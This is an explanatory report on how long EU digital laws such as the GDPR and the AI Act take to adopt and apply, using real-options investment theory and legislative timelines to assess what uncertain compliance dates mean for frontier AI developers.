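# How long EU digital laws take, how predictable their dates are, and what this means for frontier AI developers

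## How an EU law is made and when it begins to bind

The European Union (EU) regulates personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence through laws that apply in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that offer products there. The two that matter most to companies that build AI models are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act bans nine practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, and leaves most other systems unregulated, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

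A company planning for an EU law wants to know when it must comply, exactly what it must do, and who will check that it does. It learns these things at different times, some of them only years after politicians announce a deal.

### Regulations and directives

A regulation applies directly, as one text, throughout the EU. A directive sets a result, and each member state then writes its own law to achieve it, according to *EU legal instruments*, a glossary in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Its example is the working time directive, which requires rest periods and a limit on weekly hours but lets each country decide how to apply them.

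A company may therefore have to deal with 27 national versions of a directive. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they avoid that uncertainty. But national authorities do much of the enforcement under both, and some may be stricter or better prepared than others.

### From proposal to publication

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. It becomes law only if the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, agree on an identical text.

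Companies usually get some warning of a proposal. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* describes how the Commission publishes a work programme each year, normally in October, and consults the public and outside experts before it commits itself. Parliament and the Council then work on the proposal in parallel. In Parliament, a committee appoints one member as rapporteur, who drafts amendments and later leads the negotiations. The committee votes, and then the full Parliament does. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical questions and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones. Ministers often then adopt a "general approach", an early statement of the governments' position. For the AI Act, European Sources Online dates the Council's general approach to 6 December 2022 and Parliament's negotiating position to 14 June 2023.

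The treaties set no time limit for the first reading, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* confirms. At second reading, each institution has three months, with one possible extra month. If the second reading fails, a conciliation committee meets and has a matter of weeks to reach agreement. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, lawmakers settled every file of the 2019-2024 term either at first reading or at an "early" second reading, where Parliament approves the Council's text without amendment. Nearly all the bargaining therefore happens at the stage without a deadline, and the treaties give companies no date by which a law must be ready. Files that ended at first reading took 13 months on average between July 2019 and December 2022, but the major digital laws have generally taken longer.

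The real bargaining takes place in trilogues, informal meetings at which negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission look for a common text. The treaties do not mention trilogues, which began in the early 1990s as a way to save time. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, counts 973 of them in the 2019-2024 term. The negotiators meet behind closed doors and work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Parliament publishes its mandate, so outsiders know at least one of the opening positions. The compromise column is much harder to obtain. Experts cited in the briefing found such documents scattered across databases and often not published proactively, even late in the process.

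The EU's court has found that Parliament and the Council mostly adopt negotiators' provisional deals without substantial amendment. Del Monte explains that any amendment would reopen the talks. Companies can therefore first read roughly what a law will require on the day of the deal, which for the AI Act was 9 December 2023. Parliament voted on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act was published on 12 July, so companies had a nearly final text for about seven months before it became law.

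A law's text can still change after lawmakers reach a deal. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who followed the file closely, complains in a guide to the Commission's tasks under the law that lawmakers kept changing who would enforce it. In the December deal, the AI Office, a Commission department, was to supervise only GPAI models. Zenner writes in *The AI Act* that the final text extended the office's powers to many other parts of the law, and that the result is "at best" legal confusion.

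### Entry into force and application

After the votes, the presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the law, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. Under Article 297 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the law enters into force on the date set in its text or, if no date is set, on the twentieth day after publication. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

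Very little changed for companies on that day. Entry into force means that the law exists, but people must obey it only from its application date, which may be years later. The gap gives companies and national governments time to prepare. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, a short answer from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), makes the same distinction for aviation rules.

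One law can also have several application dates, which is called a phase-in. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but most of the bans applied from February 2025 and the GPAI duties from August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which reproduces the article as lawmakers amended it in 2026. The main high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The article on fines for GPAI providers began to apply a year after the duties it enforces.

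A company's deadline can also depend on when its model entered the EU market. Providers of GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two companies with very similar models can therefore face deadlines two years apart if one launched a few weeks earlier.

### What is still missing at adoption

When Parliament and the Council adopt a digital law, some of the rules usually still have to be written. The European Commission explains in *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the AI Act, that the law fixes the results companies must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice, which are easier to revise as the technology changes. The missing parts differ in form, in who writes them and in legal weight.

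| Instrument | Who writes it | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can stop it by objecting | Binding; adds to or amends non-essential parts of the law |
| Implementing act | Usually the Commission, with a committee of national experts; Parliament and the Council cannot stop it | Binding; makes application uniform but cannot change the law |
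| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding; show how the Commission reads the law |
| Code of practice | For GPAI models, independent experts, with input from companies and others | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show that they comply |
| Harmonised standard | One of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI), at the Commission's request | Voluntary; followers enjoy a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal lists it |

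The two kinds of binding act, delegated and implementing, come with some notice. The public generally has four weeks to comment on a draft, and Parliament and the Council generally have two months to object to a delegated act, according to the European Commission's *Implementing acts* page. For implementing acts, the stricter of two procedures bars the Commission from adopting a draft that a committee of national experts rejects by a qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*.

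Voluntary instruments can matter just as much. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page stresses that a company may always choose another technical solution, but the company must then prove itself that the solution meets the law. If it uses a harmonised standard, authorities presume compliance. The Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". A code of practice is weaker. The 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex describes such codes as having limited legal effect and no presumption of conformity.

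The AI Act left the Commission 39 pieces of secondary legislation to produce or initiate, according to Zenner, who read the whole text and counted them because the figures in circulation disagreed. They included 8 delegated acts, 9 implementing acts, 9 sets of guidelines and 8 templates or benchmarks, and the rest were codes and a request for standards. The law set deadlines for some of them and let the Commission choose the timing of the others.

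The procedure does not require these deadlines to match the application dates. A duty starts on its date whether or not the guidance is ready, unless lawmakers change the law. Even when guidance is published on time, providers may have little time to use it. For example, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring. The high-risk rules begin to apply to many of these providers three months after that deadline.

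### Three kinds of predictability

A law's predictability has three parts. Date predictability is whether a company can foresee when a rule will apply. Content predictability is whether it can foresee what the rule will require, in enough detail to act on. Enforcement predictability is whether it can foresee who will enforce the rule, how soon and how strictly.

A law can have a predictable date even when its requirements and enforcement are hard to predict. Suppose lawmakers adopt a regulation on AI tutors for schoolchildren in 2027, and it applies from 1 September 2030. All the large parties support the date, and nobody has asked to move it. The central duty is that a tutor must be "suitable for the age of the child". A standard will eventually define "suitable", but the committee that will write it has not met. Education ministries will enforce the law, and most of them have never fined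 a software company. A developer can plan around the date, but it does not know what its engineers should build or whether a mistake would lead to a warning letter or a fine of a tenth of its revenue.

The three also affect each other. If the standard in this example is still missing in early 2030, companies will ask for more time, and the date that looked safe will be in doubt too. Something similar happened to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which lawmakers postponed in 2026 partly because the standards were late.

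The uncertainty of a timeline is separate from its length. If a law gives companies five years to prepare, its standards are complete, and lawmakers have a record of leaving such dates alone, the timeline is long but there is very little doubt about it, and a company can spread the work over the five years. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules took less than eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the final text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. That was fast, but the original deadline was 2 August 2026, so for most of those months a provider of a high-risk system had to decide how much to spend on meeting a deadline that would probably, but not certainly, be postponed.

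A longer wait is a reason to expect more surprises on average, because it leaves more time for elections, new technology and second thoughts, but it doesn't mean that any particular law will be unpredictable.

A company's regulatory horizon is how far ahead it can see which rules will bind it and when. It can end before the last date in the statute. For example, the AI Act has high-risk duties that start in August 2028, but a company that expects another postponement cannot plan on that date.

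### Frontier developers and their lead times

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All of these are American or American-owned except Mistral, which is French. The AI Act does not use the term "frontier developer", and its nearest equivalent is a category of models, GPAI models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change that threshold, classify models below it as having systemic risk, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it is not among the most advanced.

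The AI Act's duties apply to providers that put a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that trains a model in Texas must therefore comply if it offers the model in Germany. The duties do not cover research and development before release, even when that work is done in the EU. Under this law, a developer that still wants European customers gains little by moving its servers out of Europe.

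The law most directly affects whether a developer offers a product in a given country, and that decision is among the quickest to make and reverse. A developer that sells access over the internet can hold back a feature in the EU for a few months and release it later. Opening an office takes longer because it requires a lease and local staff, but it costs little compared with computing.

Training a new model takes more and longer planning than it used to. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, measures lead time from the planning of a model to its deployment. Developers once needed only to rent a modest amount of computing power. By the 2020s they had to buy tens of thousands of chips, with lengthy negotiations and delivery times. To scale up further, they need new data centres and more chip factories.

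Building a data centre is the slowest of these decisions to carry out, although estimates of the time depend on what is counted. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which reports figures from the same institute, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. Much of this evidence comes from American campuses, such as xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate, which Epoch AI uses as examples. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also estimates that construction takes one to two years, but adds that expanding the electricity supply takes much longer, and that Dublin and Amsterdam have had to pause new projects for lack of grid capacity. Euronews (2026) reports that the average wait for a grid connection in Europe's main hubs (Amsterdam, Dublin,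 Frankfurt, London and Paris) is 7 to 10 years, and up to 13 in the most congested places. A developer that joined such a queue in 2026 could expect power between 2033 and 2036, at least five years after the last of the AI Act's high-risk duties are due to start.

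## Economic theory: when uncertain rules delay investment and when they do not

A company that does not know what a coming rule will require can invest now or wait until the rule is clear. If it can postpone a project but cannot undo it, investing now means giving up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping that chance is called the option value of waiting. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, showed that because of this value, such projects should not be judged by the rule business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever the present value of a project's expected income is at least as large as its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a general theory of company investment around the option value of waiting.

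### The option value of waiting

Waiting has this value only under certain conditions. First, the cost must be sunk, meaning the company cannot recover it. In Pindyck's example, the owner of a steel plant could sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the buyer will pay little for it. Even new computers and office equipment resell for well below their purchase price.

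Second, there must be uncertainty that time will reduce. Bernanke's working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) separates what an investor can learn by waiting from what the investor can learn only after investing. Uncertainty that will not shrink soon gives no reason to wait, however large it is. Third, the company must be able to postpone the decision. If it has to invest today or never, the business-school rule is correct.

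The published version, Bernanke (1983), describes the choice as a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. The working paper reduces it to a rule. A company should invest now if and only if

$$\text{cost of delay} > p \times L$$

where *p* is the probability that the coming news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, and *L* is the average size of the mistake when that happens. The rule does not assume that companies dislike risk. It holds for an investor who cares only about average returns, and for a given cost of delay only the bad outcomes matter. Bernanke therefore puts the motive for waiting down to caution about unfavourable news.

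### A worked example

Suppose a project costs €100 million, which cannot be recovered once spent. The project will be worth €150 million under light rules and €70 million under heavy ones, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The discount rate is 10%, so €1.10 received next year is worth €1 today.

If the firm invests now, its expected profit is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 70 − 100 = 10, so under the business-school rule it should invest. But if lawmakers will settle the regulations in a year, the firm can wait and invest only if they turn out light, in which case it earns 50. Discounted at 10%, this plan is worth 0.5 × 50 / 1.1 = 22.7 today. The firm therefore waits, and the difference of 12.7 between the two plans is the option value of waiting.

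Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Waiting a year delays the firm's possible gain of 50, which lowers the expected value of that gain by 2.3, from 25 to 22.7. Investing now carries a one-half probability of losing 30, an expected loss of 15. Waiting is better because 2.3 is less than 15.

If lawmakers instead settled the rule today, at a level that made the project worth 110, the firm would build at once and earn 10. The project's average value is the same as before, so the uncertainty causes the delay, not the average strictness of the rules. But a firm that knew today that the heavy rules were coming would never build, so certainty does not always lead to investment.

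With these numbers, a chance of heavy rules above about 13% is enough to make the firm wait. But if the project were still worth 100 or more under heavy rules, investing could not turn out to be a mistake, so the firm would have no reason to wait. Uncertain rules therefore delay projects that would lose money under heavy rules, but not very profitable ones.

The effect can also be large in richer models. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) let both the value and the cost of a project change unpredictably over time. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost.

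A government could offer a subsidy to get the firm to build now instead of waiting. In the example, a permanent subsidy, available whether the firm builds this year or next, would have to reach about 23, almost a quarter of the project's cost. Pindyck similarly concludes that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives for governments that want more investment.

### What makes waiting less attractive

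The example assumes that the project will be worth as much next year as it is now. This may be reasonable for land or a power line, but it is much less so for AI products. If the project loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, it will be worth 120 next year under light rules. Waiting then yields 0.5 × 20 / 1.1 = 9.1, which is less than the 10 from investing now, so the firm invests. The two options are equal when the loss is about 18.7% a year.

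| Loss of value per year of delay | When the firm learns the rule | Investing now yields | Waiting yields | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | After 1 year | 10 | 22.7 | Wait |
| None | After 2 years | 10 | 20.7 | Wait |
| 10% | After 1 year | 10 | 15.9 | Wait |
| 10% | After 2 years | 10 | 8.9 | Invest now |
| 20% | After 1 year | 10 | 9.1 | Invest now |

Fast obsolescence therefore weakens the case for waiting. A frontier model probably loses much more than 20% of its commercial value in a year, because better models replace it. It would seldom make sense to hold one back for a year just to learn what a standard will require.

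Competition can also weaken the incentive to wait. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) models two firms that can each make the same kind of irreversible investment, where the first to invest may gain an advantage. The fear that the other firm will move first reduces the option value of waiting and can eliminate it. More uncertainty can even make the first firm invest sooner, the opposite of the usual result. According to *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013), firms wait because they expect the opportunity to still be there later, and none would delay if several rivals could take it immediately. Stokey expects more delay in industries where products differ greatly. Frontier developers compete closely for the same customers, so they should be less inclined to wait than a company with the sole right to build on a particular site.

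The value of waiting also depends on how much the firm will learn. In the example, the firm learns for certain from the rule whether the project is worth 150 or 70, but EU guidelines and standards may leave more doubt. Suppose that after a year the firm gets guidance that points to the right outcome only 75% of the time, and that nothing better will follow. If the guidance is favourable, the project is worth 130 on average, so waiting yields 13.6 instead of 22.7. If the guidance is right less than 65% of the time, the firm does better to invest now. Adams, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in a general model, where noisier information narrows the range of conditions in which a firm holds back. Vague guidance may therefore end the waiting without making the law more predictable, because firms conclude that they have little more to learn.

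When construction takes years, a firm that waits for good news before it starts building misses the income it could have earned during those years. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag between investing and earning is short, but that more uncertainty can raise investment over some range when the lag is long enough. This is relevant to data centres, especially where the queue for a grid connection is long. A developer can sometimes keep its options open by taking the cheap, slow steps first, such as securing a site and joining the queue for power, and buying the expensive chips later.

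### When the deadline slips

In the table, at a loss of 10% a year, the firm waits if it will learn the rule after one year but invests immediately if it will learn it after two. Delaying the deadline can therefore speed up investment. Similarly, *News About News* (Drazen and Sakellaris, 1999) found that investment falls on news that information may arrive sooner, because waiting becomes more worthwhile.

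This depends on when the firm hears about the slip. Suppose it has already waited a year, expecting the rule, and lawmakers then announce that they need another year. The project is now worth 135 or 63, so investing would lose 1 on average. Waiting one more year is worth 9.8, so the firm keeps waiting and the slip delays the investment. The firm is also worse off than if it had known about the slip from the start, when it could have invested straight away and earned 10.

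If a project does not lose value over time, postponing the rule always makes the firm wait longer to invest. With the numbers above, the firm would accept up to nine years of delay before it became better to invest without knowing the rule. The same postponement can therefore lead one company to invest sooner and another to invest later, depending on how quickly their projects lose value and how much warning they had.

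Stokey also looks at reforms with no fixed date. If a reform is unlikely to come soon, the firm keeps investing, perhaps at a slightly different level. If it is likely to come soon, the firm stops investing and saves its projects for later. By this logic, a law that people expect only at some distant point should do little harm to investment, and investment should suffer most when a decision seems close but lawmakers keep failing to make it.

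### Why lawmakers are tempted to change dates

An application date is a promise about what lawmakers will do. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even competent, well-meaning policymakers have reason to break such promises. A plan that is best when they announce it may no longer be best once people have acted on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

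One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it could discourage building by refusing to pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, the government's best remaining choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams. Another example is patents, which encourage invention, but once an invention exists, society would gain more by letting everybody copy it.

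The general argument needs only two periods. Let $x_1$ be what companies do before a policy takes effect, $x_2$ what they do afterwards, $\pi_2$ the later policy, and $S$ the benefit to society. Capital $X_1$ and $X_2$ stand for the way companies' choices respond to policy and to what they did earlier. A lawmaker who sets the later policy in advance takes into account that companies will respond to it beforehand. A lawmaker who decides when the time comes treats $x_1$ as fixed, and so ignores this term:

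$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The first factor is how much companies' early behaviour depends on the policy they expect. The bracketed term is how much that behaviour matters to society, both directly and through its effect on what companies do later. Unless either is zero, the lawmaker will later want a different policy from the one that was best to announce.

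Kydland and Prescott were mainly concerned with inflation and taxes, but the idea has spread well beyond those subjects. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* also applies it to bank regulation. It fits compliance deadlines fairly well. Lawmakers announce a date partly so that companies will prepare for it. When the date is close, lawmakers can no longer change how much companies have prepared. If many companies are not ready, enforcing the law on time could mean fines and withdrawn products, so postponement looks better. Companies that expect this prepare less, which makes postponement more likely.

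Suppose a firm must spend 10 to prepare for a law, and loses 25 if it is not ready on the date the law applies. If lawmakers postpone that date by a year and change nothing else, a firm that waited can do the same work a year later, at a cost of 9.1 in today's money. A firm that prepared early has lost only 0.9, plus the cost of running its compliance system for an extra year while its rivals do without one. Because waiting saves so little, preparing is still the better choice unless a firm is about 94% sure of a postponement.

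The early firm loses much more if the postponement also changes the content of the law. If lawmakers drop the duty, the firm has wasted the whole 10. A firm that expects them either to enforce the duty on time or to drop it should stop preparing once it puts the chance of enforcement below 40%. If they rewrite the duty instead, the early firm may have to pay for some of the work twice. Much like the inventor in the patent example, the early firm has already spent its money, so lawmakers can take away what it hoped to gain without changing what it has done, but doing so affects how it acts before the next deadline.

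Kydland and Prescott propose making rules hard to change. They suggest that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years, so that lawmakers could not use them to respond to current events. EU phase-ins also delay when rules take effect, but they have this benefit only if lawmakers don't change the dates in the meantime, and lawmakers did change them for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

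Still, a postponement can be reasonable. If the standard that companies need does not exist yet, keeping to the date would impose high costs for little benefit, and no sensible lawmaker would have promised in advance to do that. Kydland and Prescott allow for exceptions in emergencies. A law could openly state a condition from the start, for example that a duty applies 12 months after the EU publishes the standard. Companies would not know the exact date, but they would know how long they had to prepare and would not need to guess what lawmakers would do.

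### The case for long lead times

If a company knows exactly what it will have to do, a long lead time makes compliance cheaper. It can build the new requirements into the next version of a product instead of altering the old one, and it does not have to compete with every other company for the same few specialists. A company that wants predictable rules should therefore not always want quick ones. Bernanke likewise counts the higher price of faster construction among the costs of waiting.

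A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the yearly cost of compliance work equals the square of the amount of work done that year. A workload *W* spread evenly over *T* years then costs *W*²/*T* in total, so a workload of 12 costs 144 if the company has one year and 48 if it has three.

A company cannot prepare for requirements that nobody has written yet. If lawmakers allow three years but the standard appears only six months before the deadline, the company has six months to prepare. The same workload then costs 288, six times what it would have cost with three usable years.

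Stokey's model supports this objection. The government announces a tax reform with a fixed date, but firms do not learn the new rate until that date. If there is any real uncertainty about the rate, firms always stop investing for some time beforehand. In one example, the tax rate is 20% and will change in six months to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal probability. The firm stops investing for the whole six months, then carries out the postponed projects all at once when it learns the rate. If the firm knows the new rate from the start, it begins to adjust immediately, almost as if the tax had already changed.

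This is close to the difference between date predictability and content predictability. A fixed date does not help much if firms are still waiting to learn the content, and they may even use it to decide how long to hold back. A distant date is not necessarily harmful. In Stokey's model, firms keep investing when the reform is far away and pause only as the date comes closer. For an EU law, the date that matters most for this kind of pause is the day the requirements become clear enough to act on, which may be well before the application date or some time after it.

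The objection also has limits, because some preparation is useful whatever the final text contains. A developer can keep records of how it trained a model, list the products that might count as high-risk and hire people who understand the law. It can also pay more for a design that it can adapt later, which Bernanke mentions as an option for technology in general. So a long lead time still helps when the rules' content is missing, but much less than the number of years suggests.

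### Data centres and product launches

The theory applies to decisions that a company cannot reverse, and frontier developers' decisions vary widely in how reversible they are. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* notes that when an investment is fully reversible, the company need only compare today's cost with today's return. Uncertainty about next year's rules then gives it no reason to wait, because it can withdraw next year. The investment has to be almost fully reversible, though. In the worked example without any loss of value, the firm would invest at once only if it could recover more than about 95 of its 100 (in today's money) after learning that the rules were heavy.

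Launching an existing model in the EU often comes close to this. The developer has already paid for the training, and would have trained the model for other markets anyway. The EU launch mostly adds legal work, documentation and support, and the developer can switch the service off later if the rules turn out badly. Doing so may lose it some customers and goodwill, and it remains liable for what happened while the product was available. An important exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

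The option value of waiting is therefore seldom the best explanation when a developer delays an ordinary launch in Europe. The developer may need time to meet a duty that already applies, or the expected fines and legal costs may exceed what it would currently earn there. Some rules reward an early launch. For example, the AI Act set a later deadline for GPAI models already on the market, which gave any developer whose model was nearly ready in the summer of 2025 a reason not to delay.

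Building a data centre is much harder to reverse. Its owner can move some of the chips, but not the building or the grid connection. Office leases and local staff are somewhere in between. Research is different because it creates new options for later. Wright's *Firm Investment and the Term Structure of Uncertainty* finds that higher uncertainty goes together with less capital investment but more research and development.

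Even for a data centre, sunk costs make uncertain AI rules a reason to delay only if the rules could turn the project into a loss. The AI Act's duties depend on where a developer offers its models, and a data centre in Sweden can serve customers outside the EU or train models sold elsewhere. Heavy rules would reduce its value mainly by lowering European demand for AI services. If the data centre would still be profitable with that lower demand, uncertainty about the AI Act gives its owner no reason to wait, although uncertainty about electricity prices or the grid connection date still might.

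## The legislative record: how long the major digital laws took

How much a company gains by waiting for a rule depends on when the rule will come and how certain that date is. The table below covers six major digital laws, including four that this report has not yet described. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms may treat users and competitors, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to deal with illegal content. The Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software.

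| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force | Main application date | Months from proposal to signature | Months from signature to application | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 Jan 2012 | 27 Apr 2016 | 24 May 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 51 | 25 | 76 |
| DMA | 15 Dec 2020 | 14 Sept 2022 | 1 Nov 2022 | 2 May 2023 | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| DSA | 15 Dec 2020 | 19 Oct 2022 | 16 Nov 2022 | 17 Feb 2024 | 22 | 16 | 38 |
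| AI Act | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 38 | 26 | 63 |
| Data Act | 23 Feb 2022 | 13 Dec 2023 | 11 Jan 2024 | 12 Sept 2025 | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 15 Sept 2022 | 23 Oct 2024 | 10 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2027 | 25 | 38 | 63 |

The months are rounded, so they do not always add up. Official sources also differ by a day on the dates of some proposals. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* dates the AI Act proposal to 22 April 2021, but the document is dated 21 April and went online a day later, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021).

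The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both took 63 months from proposal to main application date. Lawmakers took 38 months to agree on the AI Act and gave companies 26 months to prepare. They agreed on the Cyber Resilience Act in 25 months and gave companies 38. Lawmakers can change or drop a proposal until they sign it, but after that they have to pass another law to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act was therefore easier to plan for, because companies had the signed text for longer before it applied.

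Some duties also start after a law's main date. According to Prighter's *Article 50*, the Data Act's duty to design products so that users can access their data covers products sold after 12 September 2026, and some old contracts have until September 2027. The last of the AI Act's high-risk duties are due 87 months after the proposal.

By December 2026 the main date had passed for every law in the table except the Cyber Resilience Act, and those five laws all began to apply on the day set in their texts. The AI Act's high-risk duties are a large exception, because lawmakers moved their start date shortly before it arrived.

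### The GDPR's six years

The GDPR took longest, and most of the delay came from the Council. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD* shows that Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2014, almost 26 months after the proposal. The national governments in the Council took almost 41 months. They discussed the file at 11 meetings between December 2012 and 15 June 2015, when they agreed on a general approach. Trilogues began nine days later, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Timeline of Events*, and produced a deal in less than six months, on 15 December 2015.

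EUR-Lex lists the steps but doesn't give reasons for the delay. It was partly due to the size of the file, on which Members of Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments, then a record. In the Council, one of the hardest questions was the "one-stop shop", which lets a company deal with a single data protection authority, the one in the country of its main establishment. Governments disagreed about how much say the other countries' authorities should have. They agreed on a system in which one authority leads, the others can object, and a European board settles disputes.

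The election calendar also mattered. Parliament voted two months before the 2014 European elections, although the Council was far from ready. Closing the first reading without a deal meant that newly elected members did not have to start again, but it also made a second reading unavoidable. The second reading was a formality. By then the Council's text was the December deal, and European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) records that Parliament approved it without amendment.

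The content changed substantially over those four years. The maximum fine rose from 2% of a company's worldwide turnover in the Commission's proposal to 4% in the final law. The deadline for reporting a data breach to the authorities went from 24 hours to 72. The proposal required every company with 250 or more employees to appoint a data protection officer, while under the final law the duty depends on what a company does with data, such as processing it on a large scale. Lawmakers also removed most of the Commission's proposed powers to add detail later through delegated acts. The general structure survived, but a company that had started to comply with the 2012 proposal would have got several expensive details wrong.

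Once the GDPR was adopted, its application date was very predictable. Companies knew from May 2016 that the law would apply from 25 May 2018, and lawmakers never moved the date. Anyone who relied on the December 2015 political deal had more than 29 months to prepare.

Governments and some companies were slow to prepare for the GDPR. In January 2018, only Germany and Austria had passed the national laws that had to accompany it. The national authorities finished their joint guidelines on consent and transparency in April 2018, about six weeks before the deadline. On the day the GDPR began to apply, the *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers blocked readers in the EU because they were not ready. Companies could do much of the work early, since the 1995 directive already contained versions of many of the duties. But on a question such as how to word a request for consent,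 the usable lead time was closer to six weeks than to two years.

### How the digital laws compare with other EU laws

Files that closed at first reading in the 2019-2024 Parliament took 17 months on average, and those that closed at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The figures for the previous term were almost the same, 18 and 39. (The average of 13 months for first-reading files given earlier covers only the years up to December 2022. The figure for the whole term is higher, probably because many slow files close just before an election.)

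All six digital laws took longer than the average for their kind. The five that closed at first reading took between 21 and 38 months to signature, and the GDPR took 51. But these averages include many small files, such as extensions of existing programmes, so they are a poor guide to how long a major law takes.

Financial laws are a better comparison because they are also long, technical and heavily lobbied. Clifford Chance's *How Long Is the EU Legislative Process?* (2025) covers the 46 financial laws that lawmakers adopted under the 2019-2024 Commission. They took 25 months on average from proposal to publication, and most took between 18 months and three years. The fastest took two months and the slowest, on failing clearing houses, took 51. Five were emergency Covid-19 measures that took two to nine months. Without them, the average is about 27 months.

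On the same measure, the six digital laws averaged 30 months, or 26 without the GDPR. The DMA, the DSA, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act took 22 to 26 months, which is fairly typical for an important economic law. The DMA, at 22 months, was quick mainly by the standard of the GDPR, although the European Commission (2022) described it as agreed "in record time". Only the GDPR and the AI Act were unusually slow. Lawmakers spent part of their time on the AI Act adding rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal did not contain.

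Work on a law also starts well before the Commission proposes it. Clifford Chance traces the EU's law on crypto-assets back to an action plan in March 2018. The Commission proposed the law more than 30 months later. It was published 33 months after the proposal and fully applied 18 months after that. For the AI Act, the Commission published a white paper in February 2020, 14 months before the proposal. A company that follows these early papers gets more warning than the table suggests, but the warning is less specific. Clifford Chance notes that the Commission's consultations on financial laws often covered a broad range of options and never the proposed text.

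### What predicts how long a law takes

The political scientist Michal Ovádek tracks EU lawmaking with data from EUR-Lex. Ovádek's *Legislative Output of the European Union* (2026) includes a regression on 16,289 proposals, many of them decades old. This statistical model estimates how much two factors contribute, the type of law and the number of member states at the time.

The type of act matters most. A directive takes about 596 days longer than a decision, a kind of act the EU often uses for administrative matters, while a regulation takes only about 27 days longer than a decision. Each additional member state adds a little under five days, though this may partly reflect other changes as the EU's membership grew, such as its growing workload. Type of act and number of member states together explain about a third of the variation, and the model's typical error is 268 days, or almost nine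 months.

For a regulation in a union of 27 states, the model predicts

$$57.9 + 4.7 \times 27 + 26.8 \approx 212 \text{ days.}$$

The DMA, the fastest law in the table, took 638 days to signature, three times as long. The GDPR took 1,554 days. The model predicts these times poorly because it treats the GDPR like a routine regulation on import duties. A company would get a better estimate by ignoring the legal form and considering how many governments, parties and industries have a reason to fight over the proposal. Clifford Chance also considers political complexity a critical factor in every case, but does not try to measure it.

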